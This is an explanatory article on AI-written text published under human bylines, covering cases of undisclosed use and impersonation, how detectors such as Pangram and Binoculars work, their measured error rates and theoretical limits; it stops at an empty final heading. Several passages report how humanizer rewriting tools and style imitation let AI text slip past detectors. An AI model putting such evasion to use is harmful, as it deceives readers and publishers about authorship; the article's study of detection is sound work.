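# AI-written text published under human names and its effect on data provenance

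## What does it mean for AI-written text to appear under a human name?

Undisclosed AI text is writing that a language model produced, wholly or partly, and that someone published under a human name without saying so. It appears in newspapers, blogs, academic papers and literary magazines. Discussions of it often conflate the claim that a model wrote some of the words with the claim that someone wrongly passed them off as a person's own. Either claim can be true without the other. A columnist may draft with a model with the editor's knowledge and approval, and a publisher may put a journalist's name on an article that the journalist never saw, whether a model or a colleague wrote it.

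A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To answer a request, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats the process. An essay takes a thousand or more of these steps. The output is ordinary text, and unless the developer builds in a hidden mark, it carries no sign of its origin when the user pastes it into an email or a publisher's submission form.

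### From proofreading to full generation

A person can use the same program to fix a comma or to write a whole article. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, had models edit 1,000 human-written documents in eight ways: grammar, fluency, clarity, tone, paraphrase, added detail, reorganisation and shortening. They measured the change with an edit ratio, which is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer version. If a model replaces three words in a ten-word sentence, the ratio is 0.3. An unchanged text scores 0, and the researchers assigned 1 to text that a model wrote from scratch.

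A single number like this leaves out a lot. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a method for locating AI edits word by word. It measures the amount of editing by multiplying scope (how much of the text the model touched) by intensity (how heavily it changed those parts). Suppose a model lightly polishes half of one essay, at an intensity of 0.2, and completely rewrites a tenth of another. Both essays score 0.1, but only the second contains a passage written entirely by the model. Translation fits the scale even less well, because every word changes while the argument, the facts and their order may remain the writer's.

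The word "author" becomes disputed roughly when the model starts choosing whole sentences. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a study of writing tools, warns that long completions can make the system the "de facto author", while the user moves from writing to approving. Whether approving text makes someone its author depends on the definition of authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, as summarised in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), asks for a significant contribution to the conception or analysis, drafting or critical revision, approval of the final version, and responsibility for the whole. Someone who supplies the argument and then reworks a model's draft could arguably meet all of these conditions, but someone who types a one-line request and signs the result could not.

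Publishers differ widely in how much AI use they accept. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (October 2026), editor Tom Zeller Jr. explains that his science magazine, *Undark*, refuses anything that AI has generated or even line-edited, including story pitches. The Australian news site *Crikey* took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT in editing (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*). In August 2026, the *Financial Times* added a note to a column by Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann, saying that AI had condensed a longer draft before submission and that the newspaper's code prohibits AI in the writing process. Later that month, the opinion editor of the *Wall Street Journal* defended a column that its author had drafted with AI (Peck, 2026, *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex*).

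### How a name and a text come apart

A *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by Stanley Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor, is a clear case of a person signing text that a model helped to write. The column criticised the US Treasury secretary's interventions in the bond market. After social media users posted results from Pangram, a commercial AI detector, a reporter asked Druckenmiller about them. "Of course I used AI," he replied, comparing it to using a calculator for mathematics, according to Stein (2026) in *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. How much of the wording came from a model is unknown, and people dispute whether the byline misled anyone. Paul Gigot, the *Journal*'s opinion editor, said the test was whether a piece reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it. The paper did not tell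 readers about the use of AI, either at publication or after the admission, as Nover (2026) notes in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school and research centre, told Nover that the paper should at least have told them.

A publisher can also attach a real person's name to text without that person's involvement. Ben Touati wrote for the German edition of Esports Insider, a site about competitive video gaming, until March 2026. In May he found five articles under his byline that he had not written. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline*, reported the case in July. After Touati filed a data protection claim, the five articles moved to another writer's name. Then the site, which had gone offline, reappeared with 28 casino articles under Touati's byline.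 They were last updated between 15 May and 14 July, but he had lost access to the system on 9 March. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI articles appear under former Esports Insider writer’s byline*, reported in October that Clickout Media, a marketing company, denies owning Esports Insider, though several employees said it ran the site. According to its own disclosure, Abu-Fadel's article was drafted by a model and edited by a person. The dates are strong evidence that Touati had no part in the final versions. The evidence that a model wrote the articles is weaker. For the first five, it consists of odd tags in the pages, early-morning publication times and Touati's judgement of the prose.

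In other cases the byline belongs to someone who does not exist. From April 2025 at least six publications, including *Wired* and *Business Insider*, ran features by "Margaux Blanchard", a supposed freelancer. Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, could find no record of the writer, and many of the people quoted in the features also seemed not to exist. The scheme was exposed when Blanchard offered an editor a story about a Colorado mining town called Gravemont, and the editor could find no such town. *Wired* had already grown suspicious because the writer could not supply the details its payment system needed. Its editors then ran Blanchard's story through two AI detectors, and both judged it likely to be human, according to the magazine's account, which Roush (2025) quotes in *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer*. Publishers can invent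 writers too. Waugh (2026), in *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers*, found gaming sites that had dismissed staff and replaced them with made-up reporters with false pictures and biographies.

Impersonation is harder to notice because the name belongs to a real person. In June 2026 *Science* published an article on heartbeat and perception by "Caroline Williams". An established British science journalist has that name, but she did not write the article. Someone had used her name and past work and dealt with the editors only by email. *Science* removed the piece three months later. Pangram's analysis of the pitch and first draft pointed to heavy use of AI, but the published story was accurate, according to the Columbia Journalism Review account. The byline would have been false even if the impostor had written the article without AI.

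In other cases, neither claim is settled. On 3 December 2026 The Martello Journal, in *We Got Hosed* (2026), apologised for publishing a contribution that its editors now believe a model wrote. After an anonymous tip, they ran the piece through two detectors, and both put the probability of AI at 100 percent. The contributor denied it, could show no notes or drafts, and suggested that a grammar checker might explain the result. The editors decided not to name the contributor or withdraw the work, partly because they could not be certain and partly because their guidelines had never excluded AI. They admitted they did not know which uses they would have excluded, perhaps grammar checkers, translation or research. So even if a model did write the piece, it broke no rule the journal had stated. The *New York Times* does have a clear rule, but whether one of its contributors broke it is disputed.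 Pangram scored a November 2026 opinion essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert as more than 70 percent AI. Alpert told Dupré, for *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (2026), that he knew of the paper's ban and had not used AI at all.

### What differs from human ghostwriting

Long before language models existed, people signed words they had not written. Ghostwriters have produced speeches, autobiographies and medical articles for clients who lacked time or skill, or whose famous name would sell the text. Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg podcast host, said of the Druckenmiller column that prominent people had long published opinion pieces written by underlings, without much controversy. On this view, the name on a column showed whose opinion it was and who would answer for it, but was never proof of who chose the words.

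Experiments suggest that people treat AI and human ghostwriters in much the same way. Draxler and colleagues asked 30 people to produce postcards, one written alone and the others with a language model, and then publish them online with an author's name. Participants mostly felt that the AI-assisted cards belonged to the AI, but for each way of using the model, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the author field. The researchers call this gap between ownership and signature the AI ghostwriter effect. In a second study, 96 people received cards supposedly written by either an AI or a human ghostwriter. The gap was wider for the human ghostwriter, because participants were more inclined to say that the text belonged to the ghostwriter when they believed the ghostwriter was human. Their justifications for signing were similar in both cases. Signing a postcard is low-stakes, so the result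 may not carry over to a newspaper column.

AI-generated text differs more from ghostwriting in cost and volume. A reporter at 404 Media paid $365.63 for an automated news site that used ChatGPT to rewrite other outlets' stories, and it published 53 articles in a single day. *Business Insider* reportedly pays about $230 for one commissioned piece. A ghostwriter also has only so many hours, which limited how much text could appear under other people's names.

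AI-written text also differs from ghostwritten text in style. Two ghostwriters will usually write differently, whereas thousands of people get their text from the same few popular models. Shan and colleagues compared human texts with the output of eight models and found that model-written text used a more varied vocabulary (by about two standard deviations) and spread its word use more evenly (by about one). A simple classifier with 14 such measurements told the two apart more than 90 percent of the time for seven of the models, and about 79 percent of the time for the eighth. These were open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. AI-edited text had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than the originals, and its word use was less even, so the common style belongs mainly to text that models write from scratch.

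For people who collect text, perhaps the most important difference between a ghostwritten memoir and AI-written text under a human name is that a human wrote the memoir, even though it names the wrong person as its author.

### Provenance and the terms of measurement

Provenance is the record of who or what wrote a text, when, and how it changed afterwards. A byline is one entry in that record, and often the only one that survives publication. A corpus is a collection of texts that people use to do research or train models.

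Where the record is missing, people use a detector, a program that estimates from the wording alone whether a model wrote a text. Two numbers describe how well it works. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags. Both differ from prevalence, the true share of texts in a collection that contain AI writing.

The share of articles that a detector flags can differ from the share that contain AI writing. In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 articles, 500, or 5 percent, contain AI writing. A detector with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent would flag 450 of those 500, along with 190 of the 9,500 human-written articles. It would therefore flag 640 articles, or 6.4 percent of the collection, and nearly 30 percent of those would be human-written.

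### Why a byline used to be enough

Until a few years ago, a fluent article on an arbitrary subject almost certainly came from a person. Some newsrooms automated stories, mostly routine ones such as sports results and company earnings, but those programs could not write an essay on grief or answer a stranger's history question. Researchers could therefore treat almost any signed prose as human without checking. A publication date was equally good evidence, and for older texts it still is, because GPT-3, an early model that could write long coherent passages, came out in 2020, and ChatGPT in late 2022. But the date has to be genuine and show when the text was written. A last-updated date, like those on the Touati articles, shows only when somebody last changed the page.

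Shan and colleagues relied on the same kind of evidence. They took their human texts, and the label "human", from two existing collections of web writing. One collection dates from 2018, so its label is almost certainly correct. The other dates from 2024, so whether its label is correct depends on when each page was written.

Readers relied on bylines for more than the writer's identity. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025), 261 people in Japan rated the supposed writers of short texts, then rated them again after being told that AI had generated or edited some percentage of each text. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability generally fell, most of all for personal writing, although the wording had not changed. Participants said the writer now seemed less sincere and seemed to have made less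 effort. Editors also relied on bylines as a kind of reference, and Blanchard sent them links to earlier articles to look established.

Corpus builders trusted names and dates because they could not check who wrote each of a billion web pages. They sorted text by source and year and assumed that people had written it. Model trainers drew on those collections and on public web archives such as Common Crawl, expecting human prose. Evaluators, who test detectors or compare models with human writers, need texts that people certainly wrote. If a model wrote some of the "human" texts in a detector's test set, a detector that flags them correctly will be marked down for false positives.

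## How do detectors recognise AI text, and how often are they wrong?

A detector gives a passage a score and flags it if the score passes a cut-off. A stricter cut-off produces fewer false positives but lets more AI text through, so an error rate means little without the cut-off. Detectors calculate the score in two main ways. A trained classifier learns from examples of human and AI writing, while a predictability test measures how closely the words match those a language model would have chosen.

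### Learning from matched examples

Pangram, the commercial detector in several of the cases above, is a trained classifier. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), written by the company's founders, describes its training. The developers start with a large collection of human texts and have a language model write a counterpart, or "synthetic mirror", to each one, such as a restaurant review to match a restaurant review. Without this matching, a classifier trained on human reviews and AI essays might learn only to tell reviews from essays.

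The classifier is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. During training it gives each text a score, and an automatic procedure adjusts the settings so that human texts score closer to 0 and AI texts closer to 1. The developers then run the network over a larger pool of human writing and collect the texts it wrongly flags as AI, which they call hard negatives. They generate mirrors for these too, add both to the training set and train again. Each round focuses the training on the human writing that most resembles a model's, which lowers the false positive rate.

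Nobody tells the network what to look for, so it can use any habit that separates AI text from human text. Shan and colleagues found "notably" 27 times as often in human documents that models had edited as in human writing, "consequently" about 21 times as often and "additionally" six times as often. Their 14 style measurements did not cover individual words, but a classifier that reads the raw text can use them.

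Early classifiers labelled a text as either human or AI, which poorly fits a draft that AI has polished. Pangram's EditLens method instead trains on three ordered levels (human, AI-edited and fully AI-generated) and scores the extent of AI involvement. Pangram has released a free version, Open Pangram, built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small, publicly downloadable language model that was trained further, or fine-tuned, to grade texts. Shan and colleagues classified scores below 0.16 as human, scores above 0.63 as AI-generated, and those in between as edited. Totals from *MixDetect*, the word-by-word method from the previous section, rank texts in nearly the same order as EditLens (correlations of 0.91 and 0.94). *MixDetect* also reports that its total rises when a model edits a text further, falls when a person edits AI text, and hardly changes when one person edits another's writing.

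Pangram's commercial product adopted graded labels in December 2025, adding two categories, light and moderate AI assistance, between human and AI (Pangram, 2025). In version 3.3, scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 separate the categories (Pangram, 2026). These scores are easy to mistake for probabilities. In Pangram 4, released in summer 2026, the score is the probability that the text is AI-generated plus half the probability that it is AI-assisted, according to *Pangram 4 review* by the software vendor eesel AI. A text that is certainly AI-assisted would therefore score 0.5, as would one that is equally likely to be fully human or fully AI.

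Pangram divides a document into windows and scores each one. The percentage it reports for the whole document is the share of windows with a probability of being AI-generated above 0.75, according to NeurIPS (2026), an AI research conference that screened submissions this way. A paper can therefore score 100 percent even if a person wrote many of its sentences, as long as every window contains enough AI text to trigger a flag.

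### Measuring predictability

A language model writes using next-token probabilities, and it can also score text it did not write by looking up the probability of each token that actually comes next. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over the whole text. If the model gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, and if it gave every token one in fifty, the perplexity is 50. Models usually pick likely tokens, so their output tends to have low perplexity. Early detectors combined perplexity with burstiness, the amount of variation in a text, because people mix long and short sentences more than models do.

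Perplexity also depends on the subject. If someone asks a model for a story about a lighthouse that sells insurance, the result will look improbable to any program that has not seen the request. A standard contract clause is highly predictable even when a lawyer typed it. Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues published in 2024, corrects for this with a second language model. It divides how surprising the text is to model A by how surprising A's predictions are to model B:

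```
score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

log-perplexity       = -(1/L) × sum over i of log pA(x_i)
log cross-perplexity = -(1/L) × sum over i of [ sum over v of pA(v) × log pB(v) ]
```

L is the number of tokens, x_i is the token at position i, and v ranges over every token that could appear there. pA and pB are the probabilities that the two models give at that position. The top line measures how improbable the actual words are. The bottom line measures how hard the passage is to predict, using all the tokens that are likely under A, regardless of which one the writer chose.

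Suppose that the lighthouse story and the contract clause both have a log-perplexity of 2.4. The story's context is strange, so its log cross-perplexity is 3.0, and the score is 0.8. The clause sits in a context where little is uncertain, with a log cross-perplexity of 2.0, and its score is 1.2. Binoculars treats low scores as a sign of AI, so it would flag the story and pass the clause, although perplexity alone could not tell them apart. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

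Binoculars needs no labelled AI text, so its errors are largely unrelated to those of a classifier. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran it alongside Open Pangram on 1.77 million English-language web pages from before 2022, when nearly every flag had to be a false positive. Both programs flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. A flag from the second program therefore adds evidence that a page is AI-written. Agreement between Pangram 4 and Open Pangram adds much less, because they tend to miss the same AI texts. The accuracy of Binoculars depends heavily on which language models it uses. Visokay and colleagues kept the version built on a pair of Falcon-7B models and dropped one built on Qwen2.5-7B, which separated human from AI text poorly even in English.

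Sources differ on how GPTZero, Pangram's best-known competitor, works. Epoch AI, a research institute, says it relies on perplexity and burstiness, while other researchers describe a classifier that works through a document sentence by sentence. The program is proprietary and has changed over the years, so both descriptions may have been accurate at some point.

### Tests on clear-cut texts

The cleanest tests compare writing from before ChatGPT with text that a model wrote from scratch. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from news, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, résumés and novels, and had four models each write a counterpart to every passage. The table gives the results at a fixed cut-off of 0.5. Originality.ai is a third commercial detector, and RoBERTa is an open-source classifier trained on the output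 of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

RoBERTa flagged almost every text as AI-written, including the human ones, so it missed almost no AI text. On news articles it did worse than chance, tending to rate human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts.

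Jabarian and Imas rank Pangram clearly first, but the figures in the table support a narrower lead. GPTZero missed fewer AI passages for three of the four models, though with about 14 false positives. Pangram looks stronger in another analysis, where the researchers used the test passages to pick the best cut-off for each detector and genre. For Pangram, this cut-off ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. Someone checking a new text would not know the ideal value, so I would put more weight on the results from the fixed cut-off. Pangram's main advantage is under strict limits on false positives, as it was the only detector that met a cap of half a percent without losing accuracy.

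Epoch AI ran a similar test with detector versions from June 2026. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. Epoch AI also had three recent models write 297 passages from short, plain requests. Pangram missed none of these, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

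As a rule of thumb, a detector that makes no errors on n texts could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n. For 495 human-written passages, that is 0.6 percent, or six wrongly flagged per thousand. Measuring a much lower rate takes far more text. Pangram used a million samples of English web text to estimate version 4's false positive rate at 0.0041 percent, or about one in 24,000. In the best outside check, Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022. It flagged two, when about one would be expected at the company's rate. Pangram supplied free credits for the study but, according to the researchers, had no say in it.

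Open Pangram did much worse on the same kind of material. Visokay and colleagues had set its cut-off so that it flagged 1 percent of human texts in a standard test collection. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that menus and page templates triggered them more than prose did. An error rate measured on clean essays can therefore be several times lower than the rate on the open web.

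A general chatbot is no substitute for a detector. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to judge academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015. It wrongly attributed 47 percent of them to AI, while the detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none.

### Drafts that a model has edited

Detectors flag text less often when a model revises a person's draft than when the model writes the whole text. Karr and colleagues took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. They had a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, improve each abstract and, separately, write a new one from the article. At a cut-off of 0.5, Pangram flagged 64 percent of the improved older abstracts and 80 percent of the improved recent ones, while GPTZero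 flagged 38 and 49 percent. Of the abstracts that the model wrote from the article, Pangram flagged about 97 percent and GPTZero about 85 percent.

Whether 64 percent is a good result depends on what the label "AI" should mean. If it covers any text that a model has reworded, Pangram missed more than a third of the cases. If an edited abstract still counts as its author's own writing, 64 percent is the false positive rate. Karr and colleagues lean towards the second reading and warn that detectors penalise acceptable editing. Their experiment only partly supports this, because they told the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something. That goes well beyond correcting grammar, and they did not measure how often a grammar check alone leads to a flag. The rate may also be higher for recent abstracts because some of their authors had already used AI before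 the experiment.

Text drafted by a person can score as almost entirely AI-written after a model polishes it. Elena Vicario, director of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, drafted an article without AI, had a model polish it and then edited it again by hand. When *Nature* tested the article, an older version of Pangram scored it as 100 percent AI and Pangram 4 scored it as 96 percent, according to 张 (2026), *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗*, in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Vicario says the ideas and the first draft were entirely human. The detector may still have been right about the wording, which is all it can measure.

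Classifiers and predictability tests differ most on mixed text. For *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), Dycke and colleagues recruited people to write English essays and scientific texts, 95 of them alone and 258 with a language model, and recorded which tokens the model supplied. In the typical co-written text, the model supplied 77 percent of the tokens. When Visokay and colleagues ran detectors on this collection, the classifier Open Pangram flagged 94 percent of the co-written texts, while the predictability test Binoculars flagged only 34 percent. On English text written entirely by a model, both flagged about 72 percent. Binoculars averages over the whole passage, so the human sentences in a mixed text probably pull its score towards the human range.

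The same difference in definition may explain why commercial detectors disagree about newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors agreed on 88 percent of the articles. GPTZero labelled 108 of Pangram's AI articles human, but only ten of Pangram's human articles AI. Many of the 108 may have been edited drafts, which GPTZero flags less readily, or Pangram may have wrongly flagged human articles. The comparison cannot rule out the second explanation because nobody knew who had written the articles.

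### Why detectors miss some AI text

*Synthetic Sources* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human and 200 AI texts from research abstracts, Wikipedia, Reddit and the news, and neither made an error. It then tested them on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI-generated material. If all 105 were AI-generated, Pangram missed 31 percent and GPTZero 30 percent. The researchers could not confirm that they were, and the sites may also publish some human writing. The detectors disagreed about 19 of the articles, so some of those verdicts must be wrong.

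Part of the gap may arise because some test texts resemble a detector's training data. Open Pangram was trained on one portion of the EditLens collection and does very well on the test portion. When Visokay and colleagues left those test texts out, its measured sensitivity to fully AI-generated English fell from 0.90 to 0.73. Detectors also learn patterns in text from the models available when they were trained, and text from newer models may have different patterns. RoBERTa, which was trained on GPT-2 text, is the extreme case. Pangram retrains its detector for this reason, and says version 3.3 is better at detecting text from the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models.

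Short texts give detectors less evidence. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's false positive rate rose to 2.5 percent for restaurant reviews and that GPTZero missed considerably more AI text. Originality.ai returned no score for some of these passages. The amount of text submitted from a longer document can also change the result. 张 reports that in *Nature*'s tests, the same paragraph could score differently alone and inside the full article.

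Language makes a larger difference. Binoculars had a sensitivity of 0.151 on a collection that includes Chinese, German, Russian and Italian, so it missed about 85 of every 100 AI texts. Visokay and colleagues therefore used it only on pages containing English. Open Pangram reached 0.363 on the same collection and Pangram 4 reached 0.708, so the texts contain detectable patterns that the free programs miss. The AI texts came from models of about 2023, and the collection lacks French, Spanish and Japanese, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the detectors work on any one language or on current models. A survey that relied on Binoculars alone would still greatly undercount AI text outside English.

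Writers can also change a model's usual style, whether or not they mean to deceive. When Epoch AI asked models to imitate particular authors, Pangram missed 10 percent of the passages, GPTZero 11 percent and Originality.ai 18 percent. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram and GPTZero missed about a quarter of those imitations. These figures count a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a detection lowers Pangram's overall miss rate to 6 percent and GPTZero's to 9 percent.

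Studies disagree most about how well detectors catch text that has been through commercial rewriting tools, often called humanizers, whose makers promise to disguise AI text. Karr and colleagues ran their abstracts through one such tool. Before rewriting, Pangram flagged more than 80 percent of the AI-written or AI-revised abstracts, and GPTZero flagged about 60 percent. Afterwards, neither flagged more than 4 percent. Jabarian and Imas had tested a different tool a year earlier. In most categories, GPTZero missed about half or more of the rewritten passages, but Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer ones.

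The two studies used different tools, different kinds of text and different versions of Pangram, so both results can be correct. Developers of detectors and of rewriting tools also respond to each other's latest releases. *One pager brief on Pangram Labs* (2026) cites a test in which an earlier Pangram model caught 73 percent of rewritten AI texts, and a successor trained on such texts caught 94 percent. The company now claims that Pangram 4 catches 98.83 percent across 13 tools, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake per 24000 documents* (2026). Karr and colleagues tested version 3.2, so their result does not contradict that claim, but it is a good reason to wait for an outside test before relying on the newer figure. They also did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still made sense, so some that escaped detection may be too garbled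 to publish.

### Writers using a second language

In 2023, researchers reported that the detectors of the time flagged essays by non-native English writers more often than essays by native speakers. A simple explanation is that writers with a limited English vocabulary tend to choose common words in common combinations, which makes their text more predictable (lowers its perplexity) and so more like a model's. The finding became a standard argument against detectors, and some universities stopped using them or restricted their use.

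Later tests have not found the same bias in the leading commercial products. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy over six admissions cycles. ChatGPT came out one day before the third deadline, so applicants in the first three cycles could have made little use of it. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from those cycles, and the researchers found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had to take an English test. This is good evidence about confident writers of English, but it may not extend to beginners, who rarely apply to such programmes. The researchers also counted only GPTZero's high-confidence verdicts. Emi and Spero also report no bias in Pangram, though that is the company's own test.

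Translated text is harder to classify. Pangram acknowledges that version 3.3 produced slightly more false positives than its predecessor on human writing that had passed through Google Translate, even though its overall false positive rate fell. People who write in a second language also have more reason to ask a model to translate or polish their English, and a detector may then correctly flag the model's wording. Even if the ideas and argument are original, the applicant or author can face the same consequences as from a false positive.

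### Human readers

Some people can recognise AI text very well. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid readers to judge 300 English non-fiction articles and explain their verdicts. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. The vote was more accurate than most of the automatic detectors tested, even though some articles had been altered with paraphrasing or rewriting tools. Readers who seldom used such models did little better than chance, so the skill seems to come from long exposure to AI prose.

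Professional experience of reading essays does not seem to be enough to recognise AI text reliably. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each on a scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". Given one human and one AI essay, the officers would have rated the AI essay as more likely to be AI about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers appear to have taken GPTZero's verdicts as the correct answers, so any mistake by GPTZero would count against an officer who was right. The officers also judged individually, whereas a vote of five cancels out some of each reader's mistakes.

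Unlike a classifier that returns only a score, expert readers can explain their verdicts, but they read too slowly to check large collections. Five people can work through 300 articles, while Visokay and colleagues needed verdicts on more than five million web pages.

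## What can no detector prove?

A detector works only from the finished words, and some texts could have come from either a person or a model. Better engineering can remove many of a detector's mistakes, but not the ones this overlap causes. Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two sources are. It is 0 if both sources produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

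### The overlap between human and AI text

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that only three texts are possible, and that people and a model produce them with these probabilities:

| Text | From a person | From the model | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The last column adds up to 0.7, which is the overlap. TV is the remainder, 0.3. The general formula gives the same answer by halving the sum of the differences:

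```
TV = 1/2 × sum over every text x of |P_human(x) - P_model(x)|
```

If half of the texts come from people and half from the model, the best strategy is to guess the more likely source each time. Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that even this strategy is wrong in (1 - TV)/2 of cases, which is 35 percent here. No classifier can do better, because the strategy already uses all the evidence in the words. Zero error requires a TV of 1, which means the model could never produce a text that a person might write.

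*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses this limit to derive an upper bound on a common measure of accuracy, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots a detector's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it is the probability that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human text, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

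TV is also the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so its sensitivity can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging that ceiling over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the bound:

```
area under the ROC curve ≤ 1/2 + TV - TV²/2
```

At a TV of 0.2, the ceiling on the area is 0.5 + 0.2 - 0.02 = 0.68, and a detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent could catch at most 21 percent of AI texts. At a TV of 0.9, the ceiling is a nearly perfect 0.5 + 0.9 - 0.405 = 0.995, but a detector with the same false positive rate would still miss at least 9 percent of AI texts. Even the best detector may fall short of the ceiling. In the three-text example, the ceiling is 0.755, while the ideal detector reaches 0.695.

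Sadasivan and colleagues expected the total variation distance between human and AI text to shrink as models improved. Their theorem holds for any two sources of text, including a single novelist and a model trained to imitate that novelist. The distance between those two may be much smaller than the distance between human and AI writing in general.

### Whether more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that investigators often have more than one sample. Someone who suspects a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. If the two sources differ at all, the TV between sets of independent samples approaches 1 as the sets grow, and the remaining overlap shrinks exponentially. The researchers put the number of samples needed on the order of 1/TV², so halving the TV between single samples roughly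 quadruples the number needed.

If a phrase appears in 55 percent of a model's posts and 45 percent of a person's, the best guess about which of them wrote a single post is wrong 45 percent of the time. Counting the phrase over 100 independent posts reduces the error to about 16 percent, and over 400 to about 2 percent.

The sentences of one essay are not independent in this way, because a writer who starts in a formal tone will probably keep to it. In the extreme case, the first sentence determines whether the phrase appears in all the others, so 400 sentences contain no more evidence than one and the error stays at 45 percent. Schnell makes the general point that extra text cannot make the ideal detector worse but need not reduce its error to zero. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to samples that depend on each other, but any such guarantee has to assume that later sentences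 keep adding new evidence. Real essays lie between independence and complete dependence, and in practice detectors do make fewer mistakes on longer passages than on very short ones.

Existing detectors are imperfect, so adding text can change their verdict for no apparent reason. *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (deBoer, 2026) describes an essay of about 5,000 words that deBoer says he wrote without AI. Pangram labelled one section of about 300 words 100 percent AI when he submitted it alone, but labelled the whole essay 100 percent human, so at least one of the results is wrong, whoever wrote the section.

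### Writers whose style is close to a model's

So far we have treated human writing as a single source, but a detector is used on many different writers. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applied the same inequality to universities, where an assessor usually does not know how a particular student writes. Suppose the total variation distance between one student's writing and the model's is 0.05. A detector that catches 80 percent of AI essays must then flag at least 75 percent of that student's honest work. If one student in ten writes like this, the average false positive rate is at least 7.5 percent, even if the detector never wrongly flags anyone else. To keep the false positive rate at or below 1 percent for every student, a university would have to accept a detector that catches at most 6 percent of AI essays.

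Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured how many students write so much like a model. But a low average error rate can hide the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of human-written op-eds, and all columnists publish equally often. Every columnist might face the same one-in-a-thousand risk per article. Or one columnist in 200 might have a fifth of their articles flagged while the others have none, and that columnist would look like a habitual user of AI.

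Measured error rates vary between kinds of text. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram produced fewer false positives than Binoculars on government and university websites, but more on .com sites. Which detector is better can therefore depend on who is writing and where.

### What present accuracy implies

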